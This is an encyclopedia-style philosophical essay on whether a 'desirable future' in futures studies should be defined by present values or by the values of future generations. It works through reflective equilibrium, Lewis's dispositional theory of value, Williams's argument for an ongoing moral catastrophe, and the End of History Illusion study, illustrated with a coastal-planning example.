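# Defining a desirable future: present values or the values of future generations

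## Two ways to define a desirable future

A desirable future is a possible future that somebody judges good enough to aim for. The term comes from futures studies, the academic field that examines possible, probable and desirable futures, and planners in governments, companies and universities need it whenever they choose a course whose effects will outlast them. A future might be called desirable because it fits what people value now or what the people living in it will value. Since values change, the same future can be desirable under one definition but not the other, so the word's meaning in a plan is not quite clear until the planner has chosen between them.

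### Possible, probable and desirable futures

Inayatullah (2013) writes in *Futures Studies* that over some fifty years the field moved from predicting the future to mapping alternative futures and then to shaping the ones people want. This last aim is older in France, where Gaston Berger introduced an approach called *prospective* in the 1950s. According to the encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, followers of *prospective* study the past to choose the more desirable among the possible and probable futures.

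Anyone who wants to shape the future has to assume that it can still go more than one way. Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, proposed three premises about this in 1981. As Voros (2001) states them in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, the future is not fixed in advance, nobody can predict it, and what people do or fail to do now influences which future arrives. *What Should We Do in Science?*, a blog essay on choosing research programmes, cites Amara and Wendell Bell for the division into possible, probable and desirable futures. Bell's two volumes on the foundations of the field are its best-known general work. In the second, *Foundations of Futures Studies Volume 2*, Bell (2004) turned from possible and probable futures to "preferable" ones, the field's other word for desirable, and to the ethics involved.

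Voros defines possible futures as everything anyone can imagine, even if it would take knowledge that nobody has yet, such as the warp drive of *Star Trek*. Plausible futures are those that current knowledge does not rule out, and probable futures are the likely ones, in part because present trends lead towards them. A desirable future may fall into any of these categories. When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, it was only possible, because the knowledge it required did not exist. Engineers and scientists produced that knowledge during the decade, which made the landing plausible and then probable, and it took place in 1969.

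Deciding which futures are desirable requires a standard of value, while working out which are possible or likely does not. Suppose a government has to decide what to do with a wild stretch of coast. It can keep the coast as it is, build on it, or let it decay and teach people not to mind. Surveyors and engineers can find out which of these futures are possible, and others can estimate which is most likely under the present budget. An expert who loves wild places and one who finds them dreary should reach the same answers to both questions. They will still disagree about which future to aim for, and further surveys won't resolve this unless they also agree on what makes one coast better than another.

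Values also influence the rest of the field, though more weakly, because people study what they care about. In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher (2021) points out that some people worry about climate change for the sake of their consumer comforts and others for the sake of human life. Such concerns explain why someone asks how far the sea will rise, but they have no bearing on the answer. Whether a future is desirable, however, depends on the values used to judge it, and the methods that map possible futures cannot supply those values. The blog post *All Along the Watchtower. On the Relationship between Philosophy and Futures Studies* (2021) describes this as the old philosophical difficulty of getting an "ought" from an "is".

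### Virmajoki's statement of the problem

In one paragraph of *The shining* (2026), the philosopher of science Veli Virmajoki, who works at the Finland Futures Research Centre of the University of Turku, asks futures researchers where the standard for a desirable future should come from. He uses the paragraph to illustrate conceptual engineering, the practice of making and repairing concepts so that they serve research, rather than looking for what a word "really" means.

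He begins with the most obvious definition, that a desirable future is one in which what we value is as it should be. Researchers can use this definition because they have ways of finding out what people value now. Elsewhere in the paper he mentions interviews, scenario workshops and the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several structured rounds, with feedback in between. Such studies are about people alive now and how they understand the future.

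The alternative is to define a desirable future by what future generations find valuable. Virmajoki asks what research procedure could identify such a future, but he has none to suggest, because nobody can ask future generations what they value.

Virmajoki sees a problem with both definitions. Saying that our values are what matter in the future seems "a bit arrogant" to him, because values change. Researchers who turn to the values of future generations avoid this arrogance but "lose contact to current methods". Virmajoki does not say which problem researchers should accept. He concludes that the field has to "engineer the right version of the concept", by which he means that researchers should decide how to use the term productively and stop looking for its hidden essence. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he holds that a good concept clarifies ambiguous claims, guides inference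 and helps people see what they can and cannot learn from the evidence. He adds a requirement specific to futures studies, that the people for whom researchers do the work must also be able to understand the concept.

Virmajoki identifies two real difficulties, but his paragraph is only a sketch, and he does not show that either is fatal. Values change, but it does not follow that present values have no authority over what comes later. Nobody can question people who have not been born, but we may still be able to learn something about what they will value.

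Whether a concept is "productive" depends on its purpose. In an earlier blog post, *Future of Values. Some reflections*, Virmajoki writes that researchers who only want knowledge can ignore value change without harm, because every generation studies what interests it and the next will study something else. People who want research to guide action face a harder problem, because they have to get from "valuable to us" to "valuable to them". By this distinction, a team that asks today's citizens what sort of coast they hope for can use present values, because it is only reporting hopes. A government that has to do something about the coast must also consider what future generations will value. For such cases, Virmajoki recommends starting from current values and revising them by reflective equilibrium, that is, by adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit.

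### The definitions stated exactly

A little notation keeps the two ideas apart. Let $F$ be a possible future, $V_0$ the values people hold now, and $V_F$ the values that the people living in $F$ would hold if $F$ came about. Treat each set of values as a ranking of futures from better to worse. Then:

- **Present-values definition:** $F$ is desirable if and only if $F$ ranks high by $V_0$.
- **Future-values definition:** $F$ is desirable if and only if $F$ ranks high by $V_F$.

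"High" means high enough to aim for, so more than one future can be desirable at once. The subscripts matter more. $V_0$ is the same for every future, so under the present-values definition a planner judges every option by the same values, whereas $V_F$ varies with $F$. The people who grow up beside a wild coast, a built-up coast and a neglected coast are three different populations, and each may have its own view of what a coast is for. Only one of these populations will ever exist, but until the decision is made, "the values of future generations" may refer to several sets of values, not just one that is hard to find out.

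If most people today love the coast for its wildness, $V_0$ ranks the kept coast first and the neglected one last. To apply the future-values definition, the planner has to imagine how the people in each future would judge their own surroundings. People who grew up in the new houses may be fond of them, and people who got used to the decay may see nothing wrong with it.

Both formulas are simplifications, because people alive now disagree with one another, as people in any future will. $V_0$ and $V_F$ each summarize many people's values, and how to summarize them fairly is a separate problem. A workshop does not solve it by recording what its participants want. In *Explaining Futures Studies*, on his web page, Virmajoki says that futures studies is not the identification of desirable futures with the preferences of whoever happens to take part. A future also lasts a long time, and its first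 inhabitants may disagree with their grandchildren.

Both definitions use "values" to mean what people hold to be good or important. People can be wrong about this, so a future that ranks high by $V_0$ or $V_F$ may not be good. Danaher argues that even philosophers who believe in unchanging moral truths can talk about changing values, because they must admit that people's awareness of those truths, and their attitudes towards them, have changed over time. Sometimes a society keeps an abstract value but changes its idea of what that value requires, as when people came to think that justice calls for progressive taxation.

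### Value change and moral progress

Danaher gave the name axiological futurism to the systematic study of how human values could or should change. "Could" and "should" mark two inquiries. A descriptive researcher wants to know which changes are possible or likely, and a normative one wants to know which would be for the better. Both need an account of what it is for values to change at all, and Danaher finds that the basic mechanics are fairly simple. Three things can happen:

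- The circle of moral concern, meaning the set of beings who count morally, can widen or shrink. The end of slavery widened it to take in people whom most societies had long regarded as morally inferior.
- People can add to the list of things they consider good or bad, or strike something off it. As religion lost its grip on industrial societies, many people ceased to regard premarital sex as bad.
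- People can change how they rank the goods, or the beings, that they already recognise. Votes for women are a case of this, if one supposes that women already counted morally and that the reform raised their standing towards that of men.

These three kinds of change overlap. Danaher says both the end of slavery and the enfranchisement of women can be read as a wider moral circle or as a new ranking of values. For a planner, the label matters less than the fact that any of the three could reverse a judgment about which future is desirable. People might come to regard the seals on the coast as beings with claims of their own, stop thinking of wildness as a good, or love wildness as much as they do now but put housing first.

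Value change is not necessarily an improvement. Danaher's example of a shrinking circle is the rise of fascism and nationalism, which is as much a value change as the end of slavery. Moral progress is value change for the better, so anyone who claims it should state the standard by which it is better. Danaher observes that people looking back usually count a wider circle as progress, but he sees no guarantee that the pattern will hold, and philosophers already dispute whether extending moral concern to artificial beings would be progress. Choosing a standard also raises the original question of whose values to use. Past changes that led towards present values will tend to look like progress when judged by $V_0$, and future changes that lead away from them will tend to look like decline, but the same history may look quite different when judged by the values of some later time.

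### Four tests for a definition

Virmajoki judges concepts by their usefulness in research. This test is reasonable but not sufficient, because a definition could be useful to researchers and still lead a government to do something dreadful. His worries about arrogance and about how choices form values are reasons to add further tests. In total, a definition of "desirable future" should pass four tests.

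1. **Research can use it.** There must be some procedure, even a rough one, by which people can find out whether a given future meets the definition. It need not yield certainty. In *The shining* Virmajoki asks of a method only that it serve the goal for which researchers use it, and the same leniency is fair to a concept.

2. **It is fair to those who will live in the future.** They will have to live with the coast, and they have no say in what happens to it. Fairness need not mean giving them whatever they would want. It does rule out treating their values as worth nothing merely because they were born later.

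3. **It can condemn a bad future.** Somebody who applies the definition must be able to reach the verdict that a future is bad, even if its inhabitants are content. In *Future of Values* Virmajoki describes the darkest case: a society steers towards a moral catastrophe and at the same time steers its values into such a state that people will judge the catastrophe to be perfect. The neglected coast is a mild relative of this.

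4. **Nobody can manufacture its verdict.** A government should not be able to turn a poor plan into a desirable one by working on the people who will judge it.

The last two are easy to confuse because the neglected coast raises both, but each can occur without the other. People sometimes get used to a bad situation without anyone trying to make them accept it. The future is then bad, but no one has manufactured the values that approve of it. In another case, a developer might spend years persuading the public to love a row of perfectly decent houses. The houses do no great harm, but the campaign is a strange reason to call them desirable. Present values are also vulnerable, because the developer can run the campaign before the government decides and so distort $V_0$.

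## Judging the future by present values

A government that adopts the present-values definition needs a way to rank possible coasts by what its citizens care about today. In outline, its officials collect judgements that people make now, look for principles that would explain them, apply those principles to descriptions of possible futures, called scenarios, and rank the scenarios by the result. The judgements come from observation, but every later step is reasoning, so careless reasoning could put the wrong coast first even after an honest survey.

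### From judgements to a ranking

Reflective equilibrium covers the first half of this work. John Rawls coined the term and popularised the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to defend principles of justice. Nelson Goodman had earlier defended the rules of inductive logic in much the same way. Virmajoki's *All Along the Watchtower. On the Relationship between Philosophy and Futures Studies* describes three stages of the method, taken from T. M. Scanlon's account of Rawls. First, one identifies considered judgements, roughly those that people make calmly and with confidence. Next, one tries to formulate principles that would account for them. The principles will seldom fit every judgement, so one must then decide at each misfit whether to give up the judgement or modify the principle.

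Suppose the people who live near the coast agree, after some thought, that nobody should build a hotel on the empty bay, that their grandparents were right to build a lifeboat station on the headland, and that losing the old stone harbour would be a shame. They might first propose the principle "leave the coast as nature made it". This fits their judgement about the hotel, but it would rule out the lifeboat station and gives no reason to keep the harbour, which is artificial. Nobody is willing to give up lifeboats to keep the principle, so the principle has to change. "Do not destroy what nobody could put back, except to save lives" accounts for all three judgements.

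People can also revise a judgment to fit a principle. Many of the same people had been happy for a farmer to drain the salt marsh, which they find ugly, though nobody could restore the marsh either. They can now object to the drainage or keep looking for a better principle. They have reached equilibrium when they know of no remaining conflict between their judgments and their principles.

Principles are worth working out because they can be applied to cases that nobody has judged yet. In his dissertation, Virmajoki applied the method to the question of what is significant about science. He proposed that principles drawn from existing judgements can be used to assess features of science that are unclear or just emerging. A coastal town could do the same with a proposal for floating houses, on which its residents have no settled opinion.

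The wild coast ranks first of the three under the principle about irreplaceable things, because it keeps both the bay and the harbour. The built-up coast loses the bay, while the neglected coast loses the harbour, whose walls will eventually fall into the sea. The principle does not rank these two losses, so the officials have to go back and ask how much people care about each.

They may also want a principle from outside the local debate. Virmajoki mentions Rawls's view that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He grants that this principle needs interpreting before use, but it does suggest what kind of future to look for. If the poorest families in the district cannot find homes, the built-up coast might now rank first. The ranking depends on how much weight each principle gets, and two careful groups could choose different weights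 even if they started from the same judgements.

### What surveys, workshops and backcasting can measure

A survey with a good sample can show how common a judgement is among the public and, if repeated, how fast opinion is changing. It is much worse at finding considered judgements, because people who have never thought about salt marshes will still answer questions about them. Questions that force a choice help a little. Asking people whether they would accept higher rents to keep the bay empty reveals more about their priorities than asking whether they like the bay.

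In a participatory workshop, a few dozen people spend a day or more on a handful of scenarios. They hear from engineers and from each other, and they can change their minds. Their final views are closer to considered judgements than survey answers are, and the discussion can help them move towards reflective equilibrium. However, a few dozen people may not resemble the public, and the organisers choose which scenarios they see. Participants will not rank a scenario that the organisers leave out, such as a coast with a small village in one corner of the bay.

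Backcasting starts later in the process. The participants choose a future and work back from it to the steps that would lead there. If the coast is to be wild in fifty years, the town must stop issuing building permits for the bay well before then, so it must find land for houses elsewhere and start buying it soon. This exercise shows what a chosen future requires and what people would have to give up for it, but not whether that future is desirable. It can still lead people to reconsider their judgements. Residents who wanted a wild coast may want it less once they see that their children would have to live twenty miles inland.

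Even when people answer questions about later generations, they express present values. If a grandmother tells an interviewer what she hopes her grandchildren will care about, her answer belongs to $V_0$, like her other values. Researchers can therefore use the definition, as long as they know whom to ask.

### Whose values are "ours"?

The people in the workshop are the easiest to ask, but a national government has more reason to use the values of its whole public, because it acts in their name and spends their money. People in other countries also have a stake in some choices, such as what to do with a coast that is the last nesting place of a seabird, or how far the sea should rise. For those choices, "our values" begins to mean the values of humanity.

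Widening the group makes the choice of group harder to challenge, but it also tends to make the agreed values vaguer. The residents may agree about one particular bay. A nation may agree that some wild places should survive, and humanity perhaps only that nature matters somehow. A planner who insists on agreement among everyone alive could end up with values too vague to rank three coasts, while a small group's values would give a clear ranking that the neighbours have no reason to accept.

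Some people alive now will also be part of the future public. A child of five may still be walking on the beach in eighty years. Surveys usually leave her out because she has no considered judgements about land use, although she has more at stake in the decision than most of the people who answer.

### Lewis's dispositional theory of value

Metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral and evaluative claims mean and what makes them true, has its own version of the present-values definition. According to Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of a 1989 paper, something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This theory makes facts about value depend on human psychology, but people can still be wrong about what is valuable, because they may not be in ideal conditions.

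Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, interprets Lewis as holding that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person pictures fully what the thing would be like. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes desires smoking without valuing it. To find out whether the wild coast is a value, we would need to know not just whether people want it, but whether they would want to want it if they could vividly imagine living with it, including the storms and the long drive to the shops as well as the view. No survey can fully create those conditions, though a good workshop comes closer.

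Lewis also has to say who "we" are. Nolan explains that this may depend on how widely people share the dispositions, and that in the extreme case a person who calls something valuable speaks only for himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* says Lewis thought, or at least hoped, that moral agents have enough in common for a more or less fixed set of values to emerge. If they do not, the theory faces a sharper form of the planner's difficulty. If "we" includes everybody, one group with unusual dispositions could prevent anything from being a value. A narrower "we" would give one set of values for the residents and another for the developers, who might then be talking past each other.

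The word "we" is also ambiguous about time, which matters more for the definition of a desirable future. It allows two readings:

- **The fixed reading:** something is a value if and only if people with the dispositions we actually have now would value it under ideal conditions.
- **The shifting reading:** something is a value at a given time if and only if the people doing the valuing at that time would value it under ideal conditions.

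Suppose that over two centuries the people of the coast stop being moved by wild places. They can picture an empty bay as vividly as anyone today, but they have no wish to want one. Then a builder fills in the last wild bay. On the shifting reading, he destroys nothing of value, because wildness stopped being a value when people stopped being disposed to value it. On the fixed reading, wildness is as valuable as it ever was, and these people can no longer recognise its value. The two readings disagree just as much when people gain a new concern. Suppose the same people come to care about the suffering of crabs, which would not move us however well we imagined it. Their concern is a new value on the shifting reading but a mistake on the fixed one.

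The fixed reading thus gives the present-values definition, with ideal conditions added, while the shifting reading leads towards the future-values definition. Lewis writes that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that "it comes too close for comfort". On the fixed reading, the theory can avoid the implication because our actual dispositions settle what is valuable even in imaginary cases where people have other dispositions. This is still uncomfortable, because those people could adopt the same definition, using "we" to mean themselves, and their verdicts would be as correct by their standard as ours are by ours. The fixed reading specifies which standard a planner should use, but gives no independent reason to think that it is the better one.

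If Lewis's hope for common dispositions held for people not yet born, both readings would give the same answers, and present and future values would differ only where somebody was poorly acquainted with the facts. Past changes in values do not rule this out. When a society stops condemning premarital sex, its members may have acquired new dispositions, or they may have kept the same dispositions and only now pictured clearly what the condemnation did to people. Telling these apart in any one case would take a good deal of evidence, and justifying a forecast would take more.

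### What speaks for present values

The best reason to keep a fixed standard is that planners can use it to rule out a bad future even if its inhabitants would like it. People who grow up beside a fouled beach may say they are content. Their beach is still a poor one by $V_0$, and a planner can reject that future before anybody has got used to it. But if the present values in $V_0$ overlook something important, planners who rank futures by them will approve some bad ones just as firmly.

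Present values may also be what makes people care about the distant future. *Can we be bring the future into the present?* (*Environmental Values*, 2025) observes that sustainability is by definition about the future, but that it is far from clear what motivates people to act for that future. One common answer is to encourage long-term thinking through projects such as a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. The paper objects that such projects may not affect people personally. It proposes starting with the values people are already attached to, since anyone who wants those values to flourish has a reason to care what becomes of them after her death. This motive lies somewhere between moral duty and self-interest. Whether it motivates people more than long-term projects do is an empirical question that the philosophical argument cannot settle.

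The paper draws on an idea that Samuel Scheffler developed in lectures at Oxford in 2015 and in his book *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018). For Scheffler, valuing a thing involves more than believing that it is valuable. A woman may believe that thousands of antique rugs are valuable, yet feel distress only when somebody damages the one her family has owned for generations. She also has reasons to look after that rug that other people do not have. People can form such attachments only to things that exist or have existed, so nobody can be attached to a particular great novel of the next century as readers are to one they have read. Scheffler therefore traces concern for posterity to what he calls a conservative disposition, a wish to preserve what we value, which has nothing to do with conservative politics. People who love a kind of music want it to continue, and that requires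 later people to play it.

G. A. Cohen, whose defence of conservatism Scheffler takes up, wrote that a utilitarian is indifferent between gaining something worth 5 units without losing anything and destroying something worth 5 to gain something worth 10, because the total rises by 5 either way. Someone attached to the thing that would be destroyed would prefer the first option. If a developer offers to replace the bay with an artificial beach twice as good, by whatever measure, the residents can reasonably answer that they want to keep the bay they have.

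Hilary Greaves objected in a review of Scheffler's book that some of his reasons only describe how people already care, and that the moral ones may come from the broadly utilitarian fact that future people matter. The first objection does little damage to the present-values definition, which starts from what people already care about. The second is a bigger problem, because if future people matter in themselves, what they think of their own lives presumably matters too, and our attachment to the bay is only part of what a planner should consider. The argument from attachment to desirability also has a gap, because my love of the bay gives me a reason to preserve it but does not show that people who never knew it would live worse lives without it.

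A related argument rests on character instead of attachment. In *Epistemic Integrity and the Environmental Future*, Loder (2008) argues that moral philosophy should begin with what the future means to people living now, whose commitments to it are part of who they are, rather than with what we owe to people who do not exist. She applies the same idea to governments, companies and other groups. American law already contains commitments of this kind, such as the National Park Service's duty to keep its parks "unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations".

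Loder admits that this care for the future falls far short in practice. Laws that are supposed to protect the future give way to cost-benefit calculations, and people who sincerely want to consume less go on consuming. She calls this *akrasia*, Aristotle's word for failing to do what one judges best. A researcher who inferred $V_0$ from behaviour alone would conclude that people care very little about the coast in a hundred years. On Lewis's account, that inference would be mistaken, because people may want to want a modest life even while they book another flight. But a researcher who relied only on interviews could overestimate how much people are prepared to give up, because even sincere statements require no sacrifice.

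### When the ranking expires

Suppose the government ranks the wild coast first this year, by a large majority and after careful discussion. Ten years later, rents have doubled, a new generation has begun to vote, and the same procedure ranks the built-up coast first. It is unclear which coast is desirable, because the definition refers to the values people hold "now", and the time that "now" refers to changes, just as the people "we" refers to can change.

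The government could tie the definition to a date and keep using the values of the year it made the plan. That keeps the standard fixed, but it is hard to see what is special about that year. Officials who consult the present-values definition ten years later will naturally take "present" to mean their own time. If the government instead repeats the ranking every decade, each verdict is correct when it is made, but a fifty-year plan may never be completed. For example, the town could spend ten years restoring the dunes and the next ten building on them.

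How much this matters depends first on why the later ranking differs. If people have learned that the sea is rising faster than anyone expected, the earlier public would probably have changed its ranking too had it known, so its beliefs are out of date but not its values. Genuine expiry occurs when later people know the same relevant facts and still rank the futures differently. A ranking based on considered principles should last longer than one based on current opinions, and one based on dispositions under ideal conditions should last longer still, though neither is guaranteed to last.

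It also matters whether the next generation can undo the choice. A town that keeps the bay empty can still build there later, but once it has built, it can never get the same bay back. When a decision is reversible, a change in values is a matter for ordinary politics, because each public can correct the last one's choices. An irreversible decision binds people to priorities that they may reject within a few years.

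If later generations reject an earlier ranking of futures, that does not prove the ranking was wrong. Values can change for the worse, and a fixed standard would be useless against a bad future if it lapsed as soon as people stopped agreeing with it. But changing values create a practical problem even for a planner who is confident of being right. A fifty-year plan needs the cooperation of perhaps a dozen later governments, which may not share the values behind it. Today's officials can use the present-values definition to decide what to aim for, but they also need some reason to think their successors will continue the plan. A separate objection is that it is arrogant to bind those successors at all.

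### Leaving later people free to differ

Defenders of present values can reply that we value more than bays and harbours, and that many people also want their descendants to think for themselves. A father may hope that his daughter will become a musician but hope even more that she will choose her own work, and both hopes are equally his. If $V_0$ includes such a wish, then a future ranks higher when people can form their own values and act on them, and present values count against a plan that would hold everyone to the tastes of one decade.

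The reply fits with Scheffler's argument. He regards human beings as a species that keeps inventing new ways of living, so anyone who wants humanity to continue also wants this open-ended activity to continue. The reply also gives the planner a reason to prefer the wild coast, which later people can still build on. But leaving options open has disadvantages. Families need houses now, and if nobody builds for fifty years, people at that time won't be able to choose to live in an old and settled seaside town.

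Present people may want their descendants to live by their own values. If this wish always overrides their other values, they must approve of whatever their descendants come to value, and the present-values definition gives the same judgments as the future-values definition. It can then no longer be used to condemn a future whose inhabitants have reasoned their way to cruelty. If the wish is only one value among many, other values can outweigh it, which most people would probably prefer. They would be appalled if their great-grandchildren brought back slavery, even though they would be glad for them to disagree about architecture.

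Even with limited weight, the wish helps in judging some plans. A government that lets the coast decay and teaches people not to mind is trying to stop them from thinking for themselves, so its plan ranks low even if the teaching succeeds. The wish helps less when people get used to the decay without being encouraged to, because they might have considered the matter and decided that beaches are unimportant, or they might never have thought about it.

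The reply also depends on what present people want. A society that prizes obedience to its ancestors may not want independent descendants, and it would rate highly a future in which they faithfully imitate it. The present-values definition is fair to later people only to the extent that people alive now care about being fair to them. Researchers can find out whether a given public cares, for instance by asking people which of their own values they would be willing to see their grandchildren abandon.

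## Is it arrogant to judge the future by present values?

Virmajoki bases his charge of arrogance on the fact that values change, but that fact proves little by itself. Building methods change too, and nobody calls an engineer arrogant for using today's. The charge needs a further premise, and people who make it may have any of four in mind: our values are probably mistaken, we have no right to impose them, we wrongly expect them to last, or too few people hold them. A planner can have one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own reply.

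### Our values are probably mistaken

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), if it is large in scale, and if responsibility for it reaches many members of society. His "Inductive Worry" becomes an objection to the present-values definition when one adds a final step about planning:

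1. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that many of its members sincerely believed to be right.
2. Those people had about as much reason to trust their values as we have to trust ours.
3. So we probably approve of something gravely wrong too.
4. A planner who ranks futures by present values builds that mistake into the ranking, and it is arrogant to treat such a ranking as sound.

The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams adds that his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If present values are right, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He doubts that it is so special, because he expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right.

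Williams supports this with arithmetic. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident of each of fifteen independent claims, for instance that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe, or that our neglect of the world's poor is not one. The probability that all fifteen are true is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46 per cent, so we are more likely than not to be wrong about at least one. The figure depends on the claims being independent. If a single habit of mind lay behind all the possible errors, so that we made either all of them or none, the probability of having made none could be as high as 95 per cent. But he points out that many possible errors exclude each other, since prison sentences cannot be both too harsh and too lenient for the same crime. Fifteen mutually exclusive errors with a probability of 5 per cent each would leave only a 25 per cent chance of having made none.

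The induction supports the claim that we are making at least one serious mistake, but it gives much less reason to doubt any particular value. Most long novels contain a misprint, yet any given word is almost certainly printed correctly. The Romans were badly wrong about slavery but right that parents should feed their children. A ranking of three coasts uses only some of our values, and the mistake may be in the others. Still, Williams's list of places where we might be wrong includes the treatment of animals and our obligations to our successors, and both are relevant to ranking the coasts.

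His argument also makes assumptions that not everyone will share. He addresses it mainly to fellow moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts and that a whole society can be mistaken about them. Someone who denies this can say only that the Romans valued different things, and the induction then predicts that later generations will disagree with us, not that we are wrong. A weaker version of the argument still works under David Lewis's dispositional theory, which also allows for error. Williams also admits that he is no historian and that his belief that past wrongdoers were sincere is largely an impression.

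He also judges past societies by our own values, which assumes, less obviously, that those values are at least partly reliable. If they were thoroughly unreliable, his list of past crimes would be too. He needs us to be right about slavery, torture and conquest while we are wrong about something else. That position is coherent, but it limits how much he can doubt our present values.

Williams also assumes progress. He describes the end of human sacrifice as a real advance and says that the Romans had thousands of years of advances still to come. The induction alone does not show that the advances will continue. If nearly every society has had grave blind spots, the people of the next century will probably have some too. Unless errors shrink over time, the argument gives us as much reason to distrust $V_F$ as $V_0$. Whether later people's verdicts are better evidence than ours is a separate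 question.

The best reply is that we are probably wrong about something, but that this is no reason to stop judging. Williams rejects a policy of affecting the world as little as possible because it would leave our positive duties undone and our children as ignorant as we are. A planner also can't take the safe side on every question, since many questions don't have one. For example, a town that must choose between the needs of seabirds and those of homeless families could be wrong whichever it puts first.

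Williams recommends research, above all in ethics, together with savings and flexibility, so that a society can change course quickly once it discovers its mistake. Many American towns, for example, are usable only by car, and their residents would have to rebuild them almost entirely if they found good reason to give up private cars. A developer who laid out the built-up coast in the same way would make it just as hard to change. The precautions Williams is willing to contemplate are substantial and include more austere lives, less privacy, and a medical system that cares more about keeping people productive than about prolonging the lives of the old. Those are present judgements about a desirable future, and he concedes that people may one day have to reverse them too.

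### No generation may rule another

Someone who is sure that our values are correct can still object to imposing them. The argument from authority has this form:

1. Nobody may rule people who have had no say in the matter.
2. A generation that plans the future by its own values rules later generations, who have had no say.
3. So no generation may plan the future by its own values.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and critic, gave the classic warning about one generation's power over others in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's power over nature is really power that some people exercise over others by means of nature. Every generation has such power over its successors and weakens its ancestors' power by altering what it inherits. If the people of one age learned, through eugenics and scientific education, to make their descendants whatever they pleased, everyone born afterwards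 would be subject to them. Later generations might own marvellous machines, but their ancestors would have decided how they would use those machines.

Lewis's argument does not fully support the objection. He defended an old moral tradition, which he called the *Tao*, and thought it bound teachers as well as pupils. He did not regard older people as tyrants for handing on values they themselves obeyed. He feared the "conditioners", who recognise no values as binding and choose which ones to instil in everyone else. An official who ranks coasts by values she lives by is more like Lewis's teacher than his conditioner. His warning does apply to a government that lets the coast decay and trains people not to mind.

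Ziauddin Sardar, a critic and scholar of futures studies, made the complaint in terms of empire, arguing in *Colonizing the Future* (1993) that futures studies was becoming an instrument for pushing non-Western cultures out of the future. His colonisers are Western institutions, and the people they displace include many who are alive now. The comparison fits generations less well, because a colonial governor stays to enforce his orders, whereas a dead generation cannot punish anyone or stop its successors from repealing its laws. But its successors cannot recover what it used up, and to that extent a wasteful generation does resemble a settler who has taken the best fields.

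Defenders of present values usually answer that judging is not imposing. This is clearly true of some judgements. A historian who condemns crucifixion does nothing to any Roman, and a citizen who thinks a built-up coast would be sad does nothing to the people who may one day live there. But when a government judges a future good enough to aim for, it clears land or passes bylaws to bring that future about. Its judgement is then the first step in imposing, so the distinction does little to excuse officials.

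A better reply is that today's officials have power over later people because they live earlier, whichever standard they use. If the government refuses to judge and leaves the coast alone, developers or the sea will determine what happens to it, and people born in fifty years will have had no more say than before. If the government instead tries to follow future values, today's officials must still estimate what those values will be and act on the estimate. Taken literally, the premise that nobody may rule people who had no say implies that every generation with successors has done wrong.

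The objection is more reasonable if it condemns binding later people rather than merely affecting them. Williams gives two constitutional examples from the United States. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject, but too few states ratified it. The Eighteenth Amendment did come into force, and it prohibited alcohol outright instead of giving Congress the power to legislate about it. A later majority that had lived with Prohibition and thought it a mistake still needed a supermajority to end it. Williams prefers sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have experienced it choose to keep it.

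A legislature could be equally confident when passing an ordinary law, a law with a sunset clause or an irrevocable amendment. The arrogance depends on how hard it would be for people who later disagree to reverse the decision. By this standard, a town may judge that its coast is best left wild and protect it for twenty years at a time, but it should hesitate to ban all building there forever.

Yet a general ban on binding later people would be too strong. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery after the Civil War, binds later majorities just as Prohibition did, and few people think its drafters were arrogant. They seem to have protected the freedom of later people, while the Corwin Amendment would have denied it to many of them. But making that distinction requires a judgement about what is worth protecting, and the drafters had to rely on their own values to make it.

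### People expect their values to last

Another, psychological version of the charge holds that people underestimate how much values will change, that anyone who plans by present values assumes those values will last, and that such plans therefore rest on an illusion. The best-known evidence for the first premise is *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which reports studies of more than 19,000 people. Most participants came through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and around four in five of those in the main studies were women.

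The researchers asked each person about the present. They then randomly assigned some to report what their answers would have been ten years earlier and others to predict what their answers would be ten years later. They compared predictions and reports about the same decade of life, such as the changes 18-year-olds expected by 28 and the changes 28-year-olds remembered since 18. The coefficient in the table would be zero if predictors expected as much change as reporters remembered. A negative coefficient means that predictors expected less.

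| Subject | Participants, aged 18 to 68 | What they answered | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | A ten-item questionnaire on five traits | −0.14 |
| Values | 2,717 | How important each of ten values is, such as security, success or hedonism | −0.46 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | Favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and name of best friend | −0.19 |

The gap was largest for values. It narrowed with age but persisted among people over 50. In a smaller experiment with 170 adults, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge their current tastes. They suggested that people may like themselves too much to expect to change, or may assume that a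 change is unlikely because it is hard to imagine.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubted much of this. Nobody had followed the participants for ten years, so those who reported past changes may have exaggerated them. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out with a separate survey of 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about a decade apart. The two sets of scores agreed at 0.52, where a lower number means more change. The figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, which suggests that people remembered their past changes fairly accurately and underestimated their future ones. But the survey used a different questionnaire and covered only personality. Jarrett noted that the study of values had no such check. He also thought the concert experiment unfair, because people know what their old favourites did next,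 which may include making bad albums.

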